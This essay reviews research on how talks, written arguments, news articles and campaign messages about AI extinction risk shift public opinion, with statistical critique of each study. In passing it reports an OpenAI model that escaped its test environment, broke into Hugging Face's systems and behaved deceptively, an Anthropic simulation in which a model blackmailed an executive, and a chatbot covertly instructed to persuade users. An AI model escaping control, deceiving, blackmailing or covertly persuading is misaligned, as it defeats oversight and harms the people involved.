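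The fall among experts is weak evidence. None of the ten raised their estimate, and only two lowered it, by about 20 points each, so the whole result comes from those two people. The ten had also described themselves as experts, which at a public talk could mean anything from a career in machine learning to a lot of reading.

Nobody has reported asking the audience again months later, as Gates did with the researchers, so the Harvard figures give only people's answers on the night.

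### Newcomers and a long conversation

Audiences don't always move towards the speaker who warns of disaster. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against. At the start 67% of the audience agreed, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing to the opponents. However, the voting system failed at the end, and a commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* points out that such a small shift may mean nothing.

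The two events differed in ways that could explain the results. LeCun and Mitchell believed what they were saying and could respond to their opponents, while Kestin was putting objections to a guest. The Munk audience also voted yes or no, which could miss a change that the Harvard survey recorded. Someone who went from 50% to 70% at Harvard might well have voted yes both times in the Munk debate.

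The rise among newcomers at Harvard is harder to dismiss. Of those with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, so those who raised it did so by about 20 points on average. If answering twice or being polite had caused the whole rise, the estimates of people who knew the subject should have risen more than they did. The simplest explanation is that the arguments were new only to the newcomers. But newcomers may also be easier to sway because they have no settled view, and familiar attendees who had already picked the highest answer couldn't go any higher.

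So it is reasonable to expect that a curious newcomer who hears the case at length, including some objections, will usually leave more worried than they came. Experts in the field hardly changed their views after a few minutes' reading, but this isn't evidence to the contrary, since they already knew more about the subject and were given less of the case. MIRI can't learn much from the Harvard result about the advertisements it also ran in 2026, which reach people who never bought a ticket and allow no time for questions.

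It also isn't clear which part of the evening caused the rise. Hearing Soares answer Kestin's counterarguments may have made him more believable, or the counterarguments may have made the rise smaller. A third survey, taken after the 13-minute talk and before Kestin's first question, would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

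## Eleven written arguments shown to Americans

A speaker like Soares combines several arguments, so nobody can tell which one worked. In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young tried testing arguments for AI risk one at a time. Grace works at AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. She and Young had written ten arguments that AI threatens humanity and wondered whether the ones they found weakest would also fail to persuade the public. The first answers confused them, so they ran four rounds, with about 570 Americans in all and 500 in the main round. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), Grace calls the study a "small and scrappy poll" and says she did no careful analysis or error checking.

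Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or substantially disempower people. They then read one argument, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. An eleventh text was a control. It was introduced, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. If the music text changed people's answers as much as the real arguments did, something other than the arguments probably caused the changes. The Harvard survey had no such control.

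### The arguments and how they ranked

The summaries below follow AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The last column gives each text's approximate rank in Grace's comparison of how much the texts raised readers' probabilities.

| Argument | Claim | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI may give some people enough power to create a future that others would find catastrophic | High |
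| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and put them in more hands | High |
| Loss of control via speed | Events will move too fast for people to make meaningful choices | High |
| Second species | Humans dominate animals because of their superior abilities, and AI will be like a species with abilities superior to ours | Middle |
| Competent non-aligned agents | People will build very capable systems whose goals conflict with human welfare | Middle |
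| Loss of control via inferiority | AI will decide things better than people do, so people will hand over most decisions and lose control of the future | Middle |
| Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how trained systems work, and unexpected behaviour in a powerful one could be catastrophic | Low |
| Multi-agent dynamics | Competition can produce results that nobody wants, and AI will intensify it | Low |
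| Large impacts | AI will change a great deal, and large changes tend to bring large risks | Low |
| Music (control) | AI may contribute substantially to music production | Low |
| Expert opinion | The people best placed to judge put a substantial probability, such as 5%, on extinction or similar disempowerment | Lowest |

In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. Estimates rose by an average of about 1.3 percentage points for the ten real arguments, compared with 6.4 at Harvard, where people had chosen to attend and heard a much longer case.

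Grace noticed that the three best arguments describe ordinary human processes getting out of control, while those about dangerous new agents ranked lower. That would make sense, because a reader can accept that AI will help somebody build a terrible weapon without first accepting that a machine can have goals, the idea that stalled many private conversations. But she described the groups after seeing the results. The arguments from speed and inferiority both end with people losing control to AI, and someone who hadn't seen the ranking might have put them in the same group.

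The black-box argument did poorly on its own, but it may still be a necessary step in a longer explanation. García Martínez makes a similar point when she tells lawmakers that AI is "grown, not built". They have already heard why experts are worried, so the point explains how the danger could arise. Someone who reads only the black-box argument learns that engineers don't understand their product, and the same is true of the makers of some useful medicines.

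### How much of the ranking could be luck

If AI Impacts divided the 500 people evenly, about 45 read each text. An argument that did exactly as well as the average would raise the estimates of 9 of them and lower those of 7, a net gain of 2 people. To see how much that could vary by luck, count each person who moved up as +1, each who moved down as −1 and everyone else as 0:

- The average score is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05.
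- The variance is 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.05² ≈ 0.35.
- The standard deviation is √0.35 ≈ 0.59.
- The standard error for 45 readers is 0.59 ÷ √45 ≈ 0.09.

The standard error is roughly how much the result from a group of this size typically differs from the result an unlimited number of readers would give. Here it is 9 percentage points, or about 4 people out of 45. An average argument has a net gain of 2 people, give or take 4, so it could easily seem to backfire.

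Luck matters even more when someone picks the best and worst of ten arguments. The gap between the luckiest and unluckiest is usually about three standard errors, or 12 people. Ten equally persuasive arguments would therefore typically include one with a net gain of about 8 people and another with a net loss of about 4.

The same problem affects the average change in probability. If people who changed their answer typically moved by 15 points, the standard error for one argument is about 1.3 points, as large as the average rise. A single odd answer can also shift the average noticeably. Grace mentions a participant who rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. In a group of 45, that answer alone would lower the average by nearly 0.6 points.

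Even the overall rise is uncertain. About 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, and if each had been equally likely to move either way, a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time. Researchers would need roughly 730 readers per argument, or 8,000 for all eleven, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.3-point difference between two arguments, again assuming typical moves of 15 points.

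The poll still probably picked up some real differences, since the texts at the bottom, apart from the expert opinion argument, were the ones Grace and Young themselves thought worst. But a campaigner who chose the catastrophic tools argument over the second species argument because of this poll would be relying heavily on chance.

### When counterarguments came last

In early results, people often called an argument fairly compelling and then lowered their probability estimates, which confused Grace and Young. AI Impacts had listed counterarguments below each argument. With these included, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

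The group was small, but if those 28 people had moved at random, a split that uneven would happen only about once in 80 tries. However, AI Impacts compared separate rounds instead of randomly assigning who saw the counterarguments, and the rounds may have differed in other ways.

Some counterarguments could easily make the whole argument look silly. Against the second-species argument, AI Impacts pointed out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't clearly dominated them. Against the large-impacts argument, it noted that minor changes often have large effects too, so perhaps people should never leave the house. A reader who finished on that line saw no reply to it before giving a second estimate.

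One reader of AI Impacts' results suggested following each counterargument with a response. Research on persuasion in other fields supports this. Researchers who pooled many experiments found that a message that raises an objection and answers it persuades people more than a one-sided message, but leaving the objection unanswered makes it less persuasive than a one-sided message. That fits what happened at Harvard, where Soares could reply to Kestin and estimates rose.

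Some of AI Impacts' objections are good, though, and a reader who learns from them that the case is weaker than they had assumed should lower their estimate. Leaving the objections out may raise estimates more in a survey, but the reader will probably meet them later from someone who isn't trying to answer them.

### Why expert opinion came last

Expert opinion did worst here, which is odd given that ControlAI opened its briefings with a list of experts' signatures and won over many lawmakers. The figure in the text is probably the reason. Participants' estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, before they read that experts gave about 5%. As another reader of the article pointed out, participants may have moved towards the experts' figure, which for most of them meant lowering their estimates.

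A small adjustment would be enough. If everyone moved their estimate a tenth of the way towards 5%, the average would fall from 24% to about 22%.

AI Impacts has used different figures for expert opinion in different places. Its *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* gives 5% as an example, while *Ten arguments* gives a range from 0.4% to 5%, which would probably have lowered readers' estimates further. According to the *FAQ* on its expert survey, the median answer to each of the three extinction questions in 2023 was 5% or 10%. Quoting 10% would have put the experts' estimate close to the typical participant's.

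Wilson's pilot study fits this explanation. His expert text also mentioned a 5% chance, along with an open letter and some well-known names. On a scale from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned), that text averaged 1.52, second only to the loss-of-control story at 1.88. His participants gave no probability of their own, so they had nothing to compare with the experts' 5%. The ranking may be due to chance, but the expert text clearly didn't do badly.

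Someone's concern can also rise while their probability estimate falls. A person who says 11% without much thought may not expect anything to happen. If they learn that researchers have considered the question and still give 5%, they might lower their number and start to worry. That would count as a failure in AI Impacts' poll. A speaker who quotes the 5% figure should therefore explain why it is alarming, for instance by asking whether anyone would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing.

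### How the answer box changed the answer

AI Impacts collected probabilities in three ways: a text box, a slider, and buttons showing ranges. People changed their answers most often with the slider, both up and down. Grace thinks this is because it is hard to hit the same number twice without remembering it, so some of those people may not have changed their minds.

People gave substantially lower first estimates with buttons than with a text box. The buttons included "less than 1%" and "1–5%", and Young suggested that seeing these options made a low answer more acceptable. People changed their answers about as often with buttons as with the text box, which surprised Grace. Buttons should have hidden small changes, since someone can go from 8% to 20% without leaving the 5–25% button.

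The averages also depend on how AI Impacts converted the probability range on each answer button into a single number. It used something like the geometric mean of each range, which makes 1–5% about 2% and 5–25% about 11%. A change in a reader's real estimate from just under 5% to just over 5% could therefore count as a rise of 9 points.

Other surveys have found a much larger effect of format. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) introduces a report that includes a survey of 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, researchers gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The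 researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. But people with a firm belief about the risk wouldn't give answers that far apart.

Averages can also hide how widely people differ. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was around 1%, but the median was around 15%. Results are even harder to compare when a poll offers words instead of numbers. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct.

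A lay person's stated p(doom) therefore depends partly on the questionnaire. Comparing the same person's answers before and after an argument avoids some of this problem, provided the format stays the same. Comparing AI Impacts' average of 24% with the 50.5% at Harvard is of very little use because the audiences, questions and formats all differed.

### Compelling, but about what?

The music text was the third most compelling of the eleven but ranked third from last at raising probabilities. Grace took this as evidence against the idea that the public can recognise an argument as more compelling than random noise.

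A careful reader could have rated the music argument highly and still seen that it had nothing to do with extinction. The claim that AI will contribute to music is plausible, and the question about how compelling the argument was didn't specify what it was supposed to prove. The ratings were also close together, with every text averaging between 2 and 3 out of 5, so small chance differences could move a text several places in the ranking.

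The COVID-19 pre-tests had a similar problem, and researchers disagree about how far to trust ratings of persuasiveness. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between these ratings and people's attitudes, and presents this as support for using the ratings to pre-test messages. But *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) argues that such a correlation can't show which of two messages works better.

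An invented example shows why. Three people read message A, rate it 3, 4 and 5, and raise their estimates by 0, 1 and 2 points. Three others read message B, rate it 1, 2 and 3, and raise theirs by 2, 3 and 4 points. Within each group, people who rated the message higher raised their estimates more. But B raised estimates more than A despite its lower ratings, so a campaign that chose between them by ratings would pick the less persuasive message.

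Field's experts were a milder case, since the passage they rated most convincing didn't clearly change their beliefs more than the others did.

### Do other tests agree?

The largest comparable test dates from 2016, when Scott Alexander asked about 3,000 readers of his blog Slate Star Codex to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth, on whether the world is a simulation, was a placebo. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) reports that concern rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale. The AI essays did significantly better than the placebo but didn't differ significantly from one another, even with roughly 600 readers per group. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

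Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument. These are the average ratings of how likely each was, out of 10:

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| It becomes superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| It becomes superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligent AI turns hostile | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| A hostile superintelligence defeats humans | 6.8 | 7.1 |

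Readers were most doubtful about when human-level AI would arrive and whether it would then improve very quickly. They found it easier to accept that a hostile superintelligence would win, a claim some of Trötzmüller's sceptics doubted.

This shows better than AI Impacts' poll does that a written case can raise concern and that some of the rise lasts. However, about 60% of the participants already knew the subject fairly well, and many liked Alexander's writing. One commenter wondered whether the result would hold if someone less beloved ran the experiment. The essays also made many of the same points, so their similar results don't prove that individual arguments are interchangeable.

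Small average differences can hide strong reactions. One participant stopped reading an essay when its writer told her, wrongly, that she would expect a clever AI to realise that making paperclips is stupid. She felt patronised. The writer replied that he had been trying to answer the most common objection; in conversation, he could have first asked whether she held it.

Newer tests from 2025 and 2026 don't settle the ranking. Wilson's and Field's studies are even smaller than AI Impacts' main round. The larger study in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), with 1,063 respondents, compares existential risk with themes such as jobs and children, rather than comparing different arguments for the same danger. In persuasion research generally, choices such as whether to include a story usually make only a small difference, and the option that works better on average often does worse in a particular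 case.

A more recent test raises the possibility that describing a real incident could persuade people, which AI Impacts didn't examine. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. In July, the script said that people should take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

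Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figures, and other parts of the script changed too. For example, the August version acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. Still, none of AI Impacts' eleven texts relied on a real incident of an AI system escaping human control. Grace and Young had far fewer such incidents to choose from in 2024.

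## News articles about extinction, fear and present harms

AI Impacts gave each participant a single argument on its own. Newspaper readers meet the same arguments inside an article, with a headline, a quoted expert and a tone, and several researchers have tested how such articles affect people's views. Some critics of the coverage fear that thinking about extinction will stop people from thinking about the harm AI is already doing.

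### The charge of distraction

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe. The same article also complains, on behalf of the global South, that wealthy people elsewhere try to prevent future suffering while ignoring present suffering.

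The charge has some merit. Biased hiring programs already deny people jobs, while extinction is a forecast, and newspapers and parliaments can deal with only so many issues. Critics also suspect that the forecast suits technology companies because it makes their products sound powerful and draws attention away from faults that regulators could make them fix.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the part of the charge that concerns the public. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were randomly assigned either to a control group that read no headlines or to read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate harms such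 as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not differ between the groups.

In the first study, participants rated whether AI would cause, or be capable of causing, each kind of outcome. This question might have mixed up two things, so in the second study Hoes and Gilardi asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study included all three questions. The table shows the effect of the catastrophe headlines. An asterisk marks a change that either could easily be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests, or narrowly missed their threshold.

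| Rating | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Immediate harms are likely (1–10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Immediate harms would have a significant impact (1–10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The researchers had to allow for chance results because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of the 69 tests would probably pass the usual significance threshold by luck.

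If catastrophe headlines distracted people from present harms, the last three rows should show falls, but only one of the six figures does. That fall, of 0.42 points in ratings of how much immediate harms would matter, narrowly missed the threshold, and a critic could reasonably take it seriously. But the third study didn't reproduce it. That study's published p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of more than 0.2 points there would be surprising.

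The results of the two studies still differ by half a point, more than chance would usually produce. Half the participants in the second study were British, and each participant rated only one statement about immediate harms, while those in the third study were all American and rated every statement. Either difference might have contributed to the gap.

Participants also remained more worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they had read, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and that immediate harms were more likely. Yet they rated the impact of both about the same, which is strange if they were picturing the end of humanity. Perhaps many weren't, or perhaps they used the scale to show how seriously they took the idea of a catastrophe.

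### Legislators, editors and money

Participants didn't have to choose between risks and could rate both bias and extinction 9 out of 10, but a parliamentary committee can't hold inquiries into both at the same time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. Hoes was more cautious than the title of her article when she said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

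Limited evidence suggests that extinction hasn't crowded present harms out of the news. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news coverage of AI risks with academic papers and found that the news put more stress on tangible harms to society. Misuse ranked second among the risks in the news and third in the academic papers, and misinformation was also more prominent in the news. However, nobody knows what editors would have published if they had never heard of extinction risk.

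*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) answers the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by breaking it into claims that each need evidence. One is that the talk increases hype and investment, which then cause the distraction. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did bring in money, a critic would still have to show that the money kept anyone from dealing with present harms.

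The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and advises readers to assume that such claims are false unless someone shows otherwise. It points out that Hoes referred to "sci-fi doom" when she announced her results, so any bias she had probably didn't favour people who warn about extinction. The effect of deepfakes on some of the lawmakers García Martínez met also suggests that one worry can lead to another.

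A speaker who hears this objection can therefore reply that reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care much less about present harms. But when the objection comes from someone who studies biased welfare software and has just lost a grant to a project on superintelligence, it is about funding, which the Zurich experiments don't address.

A speaker can also talk about both present harms and extinction. After its focus groups, Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moving on to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and only then discussing future catastrophe. That order may also encourage action, since *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that messages centred on extinction haven't produced sustained mobilisation.

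### Frightening and hopeful articles

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger tested whether an article about catastrophe should frighten its readers. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained that powerful AI could lead to catastrophe if bad actors misused it or people lost control of it. One focused on the risks, another on promising efforts to reduce them, and the third began with fear and ended with hope.

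The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest rating, 7 out of 7, compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people compared with 6. Its readers were also a third as likely as the control group to choose the lowest rating. The article would probably have raised perceived risk even more if readers had found it more credible.

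Fear had no such advantage when Roniger asked about regulation. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article were more inclined to think regulation would work, which seems to have made up for their being less afraid. The parliamentarian who stopped García Martínez to ask what a person could do about the danger also needed to hear about a response that might work.

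The frightening article again had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to want one. That is reasonable, because a reader who has just learned that researchers are making progress has less reason to want a pause. The frightening and hopeful articles both slightly increased people's intention to read more about the risks and to bring them up in conversation over the next six months. Roniger didn't follow up to see whether they did.

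Roniger used only one article for each tone and acknowledges that the articles differed in other ways. She also says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. To separate the emotion from the rest of the article, she asked readers what they had felt, and the more frightened ones saw more risk. But she randomly assigned only the articles, not the fear, and readers may have become frightened because they found the argument convincing.

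Another possibility is that articles work when readers can picture what they describe. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* summarises an honours thesis for which Tabi Ward asked 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia to read a short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition or a harmful chatbot. Stories about one identifiable victim raised concern more than stories that gave statistics, apparently because they were more vivid.

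This is awkward for anyone explaining extinction, which would have billions of victims but has none yet. Still, the most compelling story in Ward's experiment was about an invented future victim of a nerve agent designed with AI. A speaker could do the same for loss of control by describing one person's day as it happens. A commenter on Ward's results sensibly added that raising concern is a good goal only if the listener also comes to understand something true.

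### Early tests with articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory tries to make the public aware of extinction risks. In December 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, its researcher Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 Americans and Dutch people before and after they read a news article or watched a video about AI and extinction. According to the group's *Paper Summary*, participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it more than articles. Like the Harvard survey, this one had no control group.

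The group tested seven more items on 350 Americans in April 2023. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* reports that the average rise in estimates ranged from about 4 to 11 points and was largest for an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*. Items from outlets that readers trusted tended to raise estimates more, though a Fox News video raised them about as much as *The Economist* did. Each item had only 50 readers or viewers, so the ranking is barely more reliable than AI Impacts' ranking of arguments.

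Since then, more people have come to think of AI as an extinction risk without being prompted. Before showing people anything, the Existential Risk Observatory asked them to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. In December 2022, 7% mentioned AI, compared with 34% in the latest survey, late in 2026. An article that introduced the idea to most of its readers in 2022 would now reach many who had already thought of it.

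### Human-like wording

Another complaint about AI coverage is that it describes software as if it were a person. A reader who reads that a model "thinks" or "decides" may overestimate what it can do, or fear it for the wrong reasons. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 815 Americans with no background in computing. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The analysis excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong.

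Four of the five packets were neutral explanations of either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Hou and colleagues wrote two versions of each. In one version of the language-model packet, they wrote that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

On 12 of 13 measures of people's views, including loss of control and AI's effect on society, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the two wordings. On the other measure, it was unclear. A speaker's occasional "the AI thinks" probably won't mislead an audience about the technology.

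But Hou and colleagues changed the wording only in neutral explanations, not in warnings. They did not compare "the AI wants to stay switched on" with a plainer description of the same behaviour. A phrase like the first started Anna and Martin's argument over lunch.

#### The packet on severe risks

The fifth packet contained three articles about the dangers of AI: a paper on catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, a news story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which a model blackmailed an executive. Among the 97 people who read it, the average opinion of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, where a higher number means a better opinion. Their confidence in safety testing also fell, from 2.17 to 1.85.

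Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers only with their earlier answers. But readers were randomly assigned to packets, so those who read the neutral explanations can serve as a comparison group. That group became slightly more positive on both questions, by about 0.1 and 0.2 points. Relative to that group, the severe-risk packet lowered both ratings by about half a point.

The comparison is especially useful for safety testing and for loss of control, the outcome that matters most here, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about each before and after the reading. For loss of control, participants first said how far they agreed with statements such as that people may come to rely too much on AI. After the reading, the statements were more extreme, such as that people may be unable to turn off very advanced systems.

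Agreement fell in every group, as one would expect when the statements get harder to accept. It fell by 0.14 points among readers of the severe-risk packet, which Hou and colleagues count as inconclusive, and by about 0.35 among those who had read about language models. The warnings may therefore have raised concern about loss of control by around 0.2 points, with the change of questions hiding the rise. Asking everyone the same questions twice would have made this much clearer.

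The packet didn't change people's overall view of whether AI would replace human workers. They seem to have come to think worse of AI without expecting it to take over more of what doctors and teachers do. In the four-step argument, the articles affected readers' views of the danger more than their views of capability.

### How far people moved, and for how long

These experiments used different scales, but dividing each change by the range of its scale gives a rough comparison.

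| What people read or watched | What they rated | Average change | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five headlines (Hoes and Gilardi) | AI's capability of causing catastrophe | +0.25 to +0.28 | 6–7% |
| One article or video, 2022 (Existential Risk Observatory) | Chance of extinction | +6.8 points | 7% |
| One article or video, 2023 (Existential Risk Observatory) | Concern about extinction | +0.7 to +1.5 | 7–15% |
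| Seven or eight pages (Hou and colleagues) | AI's effect on society | −0.40 | 10% |
| Seven or eight pages (Hou and colleagues) | Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | 8% |

Only the first row compares people with a control group. The percentages also look similar partly because of the scales the studies happened to use. When Hoes and Gilardi asked about capability on a ten-point scale instead of a five-point one in their third study, the rise was only about 3% of the scale and could have been chance. Still, none of these materials changed people's views dramatically on average, and several pages of warnings didn't clearly have much more effect than five headlines.

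Most of these participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A reader of *Paper Summary* warned that Prolific's members are unusually liberal and educated, but this matters less to a speaker with an educated audience than to a pollster.

Every figure in the table comes from a survey that people finished soon after reading or watching, with no follow-up, so the best guide to how long the effects last comes from persuasion experiments on other subjects. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), human persuaders moved people's attitudes by 7.3 percentage points in a written conversation, but only 0.4 points remained at a follow-up, typically ten months later. AI persuaders moved people by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained. If the 6.8-point rise that Georgiadis found faded as fast as the human persuaders' effect, less than half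 a point would be left after ten months.

Effects can fade even when people hear the message more than once. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which a chatbot had secret instructions to argue that social media benefits mental health whenever the topic came up. Users' attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations while the instructions were in force. Nine weeks after they ended, the shift was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. By contrast, the essays on Slate Star Codex kept about two-thirds of their effect for a month.

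News coverage differs from all of these because it doesn't stop after one article. The share of Americans who name AI as a possible cause of extinction may be growing because of many small effects that never had time to fade. The Existential Risk Observatory suspects that faster AI progress and the incidents of summer 2026 caused the latest rise. Since most people learned of those incidents from the news, its surveys can't separate the effect of the events from the effect of the coverage.

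## Which harms make people willing to act

Someone who names AI as a possible cause of extinction may never do anything about it. Campaigners want signatures, letters and votes, so they need to know which harms make people act. Two organisations have looked into this, and extinction came last in both studies. In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand rules for AI, found that Americans responded best to messages about jobs and children. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, found that environmental harm made people in Britain most willing to act, with jobs well behind.

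### Seismic's test of 18 messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes a MaxDiff survey in which Seismic tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

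Fifteen questions with four messages each make 60 showings, so a respondent saw each message about 3.3 times and each theme about ten times. A simple way to score a theme is to count how often the respondent picked its messages as best, subtract how often they picked them as worst, and divide by the number of showings. Here is how that might look for one invented respondent:

| Theme | Shown | Best | Worst | Score |
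|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 11 | 5 | 1 | +0.36 |
| Children | 9 | 4 | 1 | +0.33 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 10 | 3 | 2 | +0.10 |
| Mental health | 10 | 1 | 3 | −0.20 |
| Inequality | 9 | 1 | 3 | −0.22 |
| Existential risk | 11 | 1 | 5 | −0.36 |

Every question produces one best and one worst pick, so the scores average zero across this particular list. The method stops people from calling everything compelling, which is a common problem with ratings. But the table would look the same whether a respondent was ready to write to a senator about all six themes or none, so Seismic's result doesn't show that the extinction messages had no effect.

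#### Three sentences per theme

Each message appeared about 3,500 times across all respondents, so luck in who answered can't have changed the ranking of messages much. The results for themes are less reliable because each theme had only three messages. People disliked one mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," so much that it pulled the theme's average below zero. Without it, the average was zero.

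Seismic's researchers conclude that the theme matters more than how a message presents it. That may be true of jobs and children, which did well however the message presented them. But in Engagious's focus groups, a real incident worked better than warnings from company heads, which suggests that a different three-sentence message about existential risk might have scored better.

Seismic kept the messages similar in length, which probably favours familiar harms. Everyone knows what it means to lose a job, but a sentence about extinction has to stand in for a four-step argument, and most readers won't have heard any of the steps. The test is therefore a reasonable guide to writing short messages, such as posters, but a poor guide to conversation, where there is time to explain the argument.

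The ranking also varied more by group than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, existential risk was the worst-performing theme across all demographics, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, while people aged 25 to 34 responded most to messages about inequality.

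People may also be wrong about what would get them to act. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a test of online adverts for climate activism. Focus groups had said they preferred polite requests, but adverts that urged people to act did better. Seismic asked people for their preferences and didn't check whether anyone signed anything.

### Social Change Lab's test of 11 harms

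Social Change Lab ran a randomised experiment with 3,467 British adults. It tested 11 arguments, on topics including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction. The experiment measured how willing people were to act after reading, and it also included a real action. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to search for a convenient result afterwards.

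*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder new to AI safety, gives some of the scores on the lab's index: environmental harm 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The lab's own short account, in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), gives the same order without the numbers. Neither explains how the lab calculated the index.

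A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab gave the best-performing harm 100 and scaled the others against it. If zero means no effect, extinction had about a seventh of the effect of environmental harm, but the scores don't show how large either effect was. If the environmental text raised willingness to act by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the extinction text would have raised it by 1.4, a difference that should matter to a campaigner. Effects of 1 point and 0.14 points would produce the same scores, but that difference would be too small to justify redesigning a leaflet.

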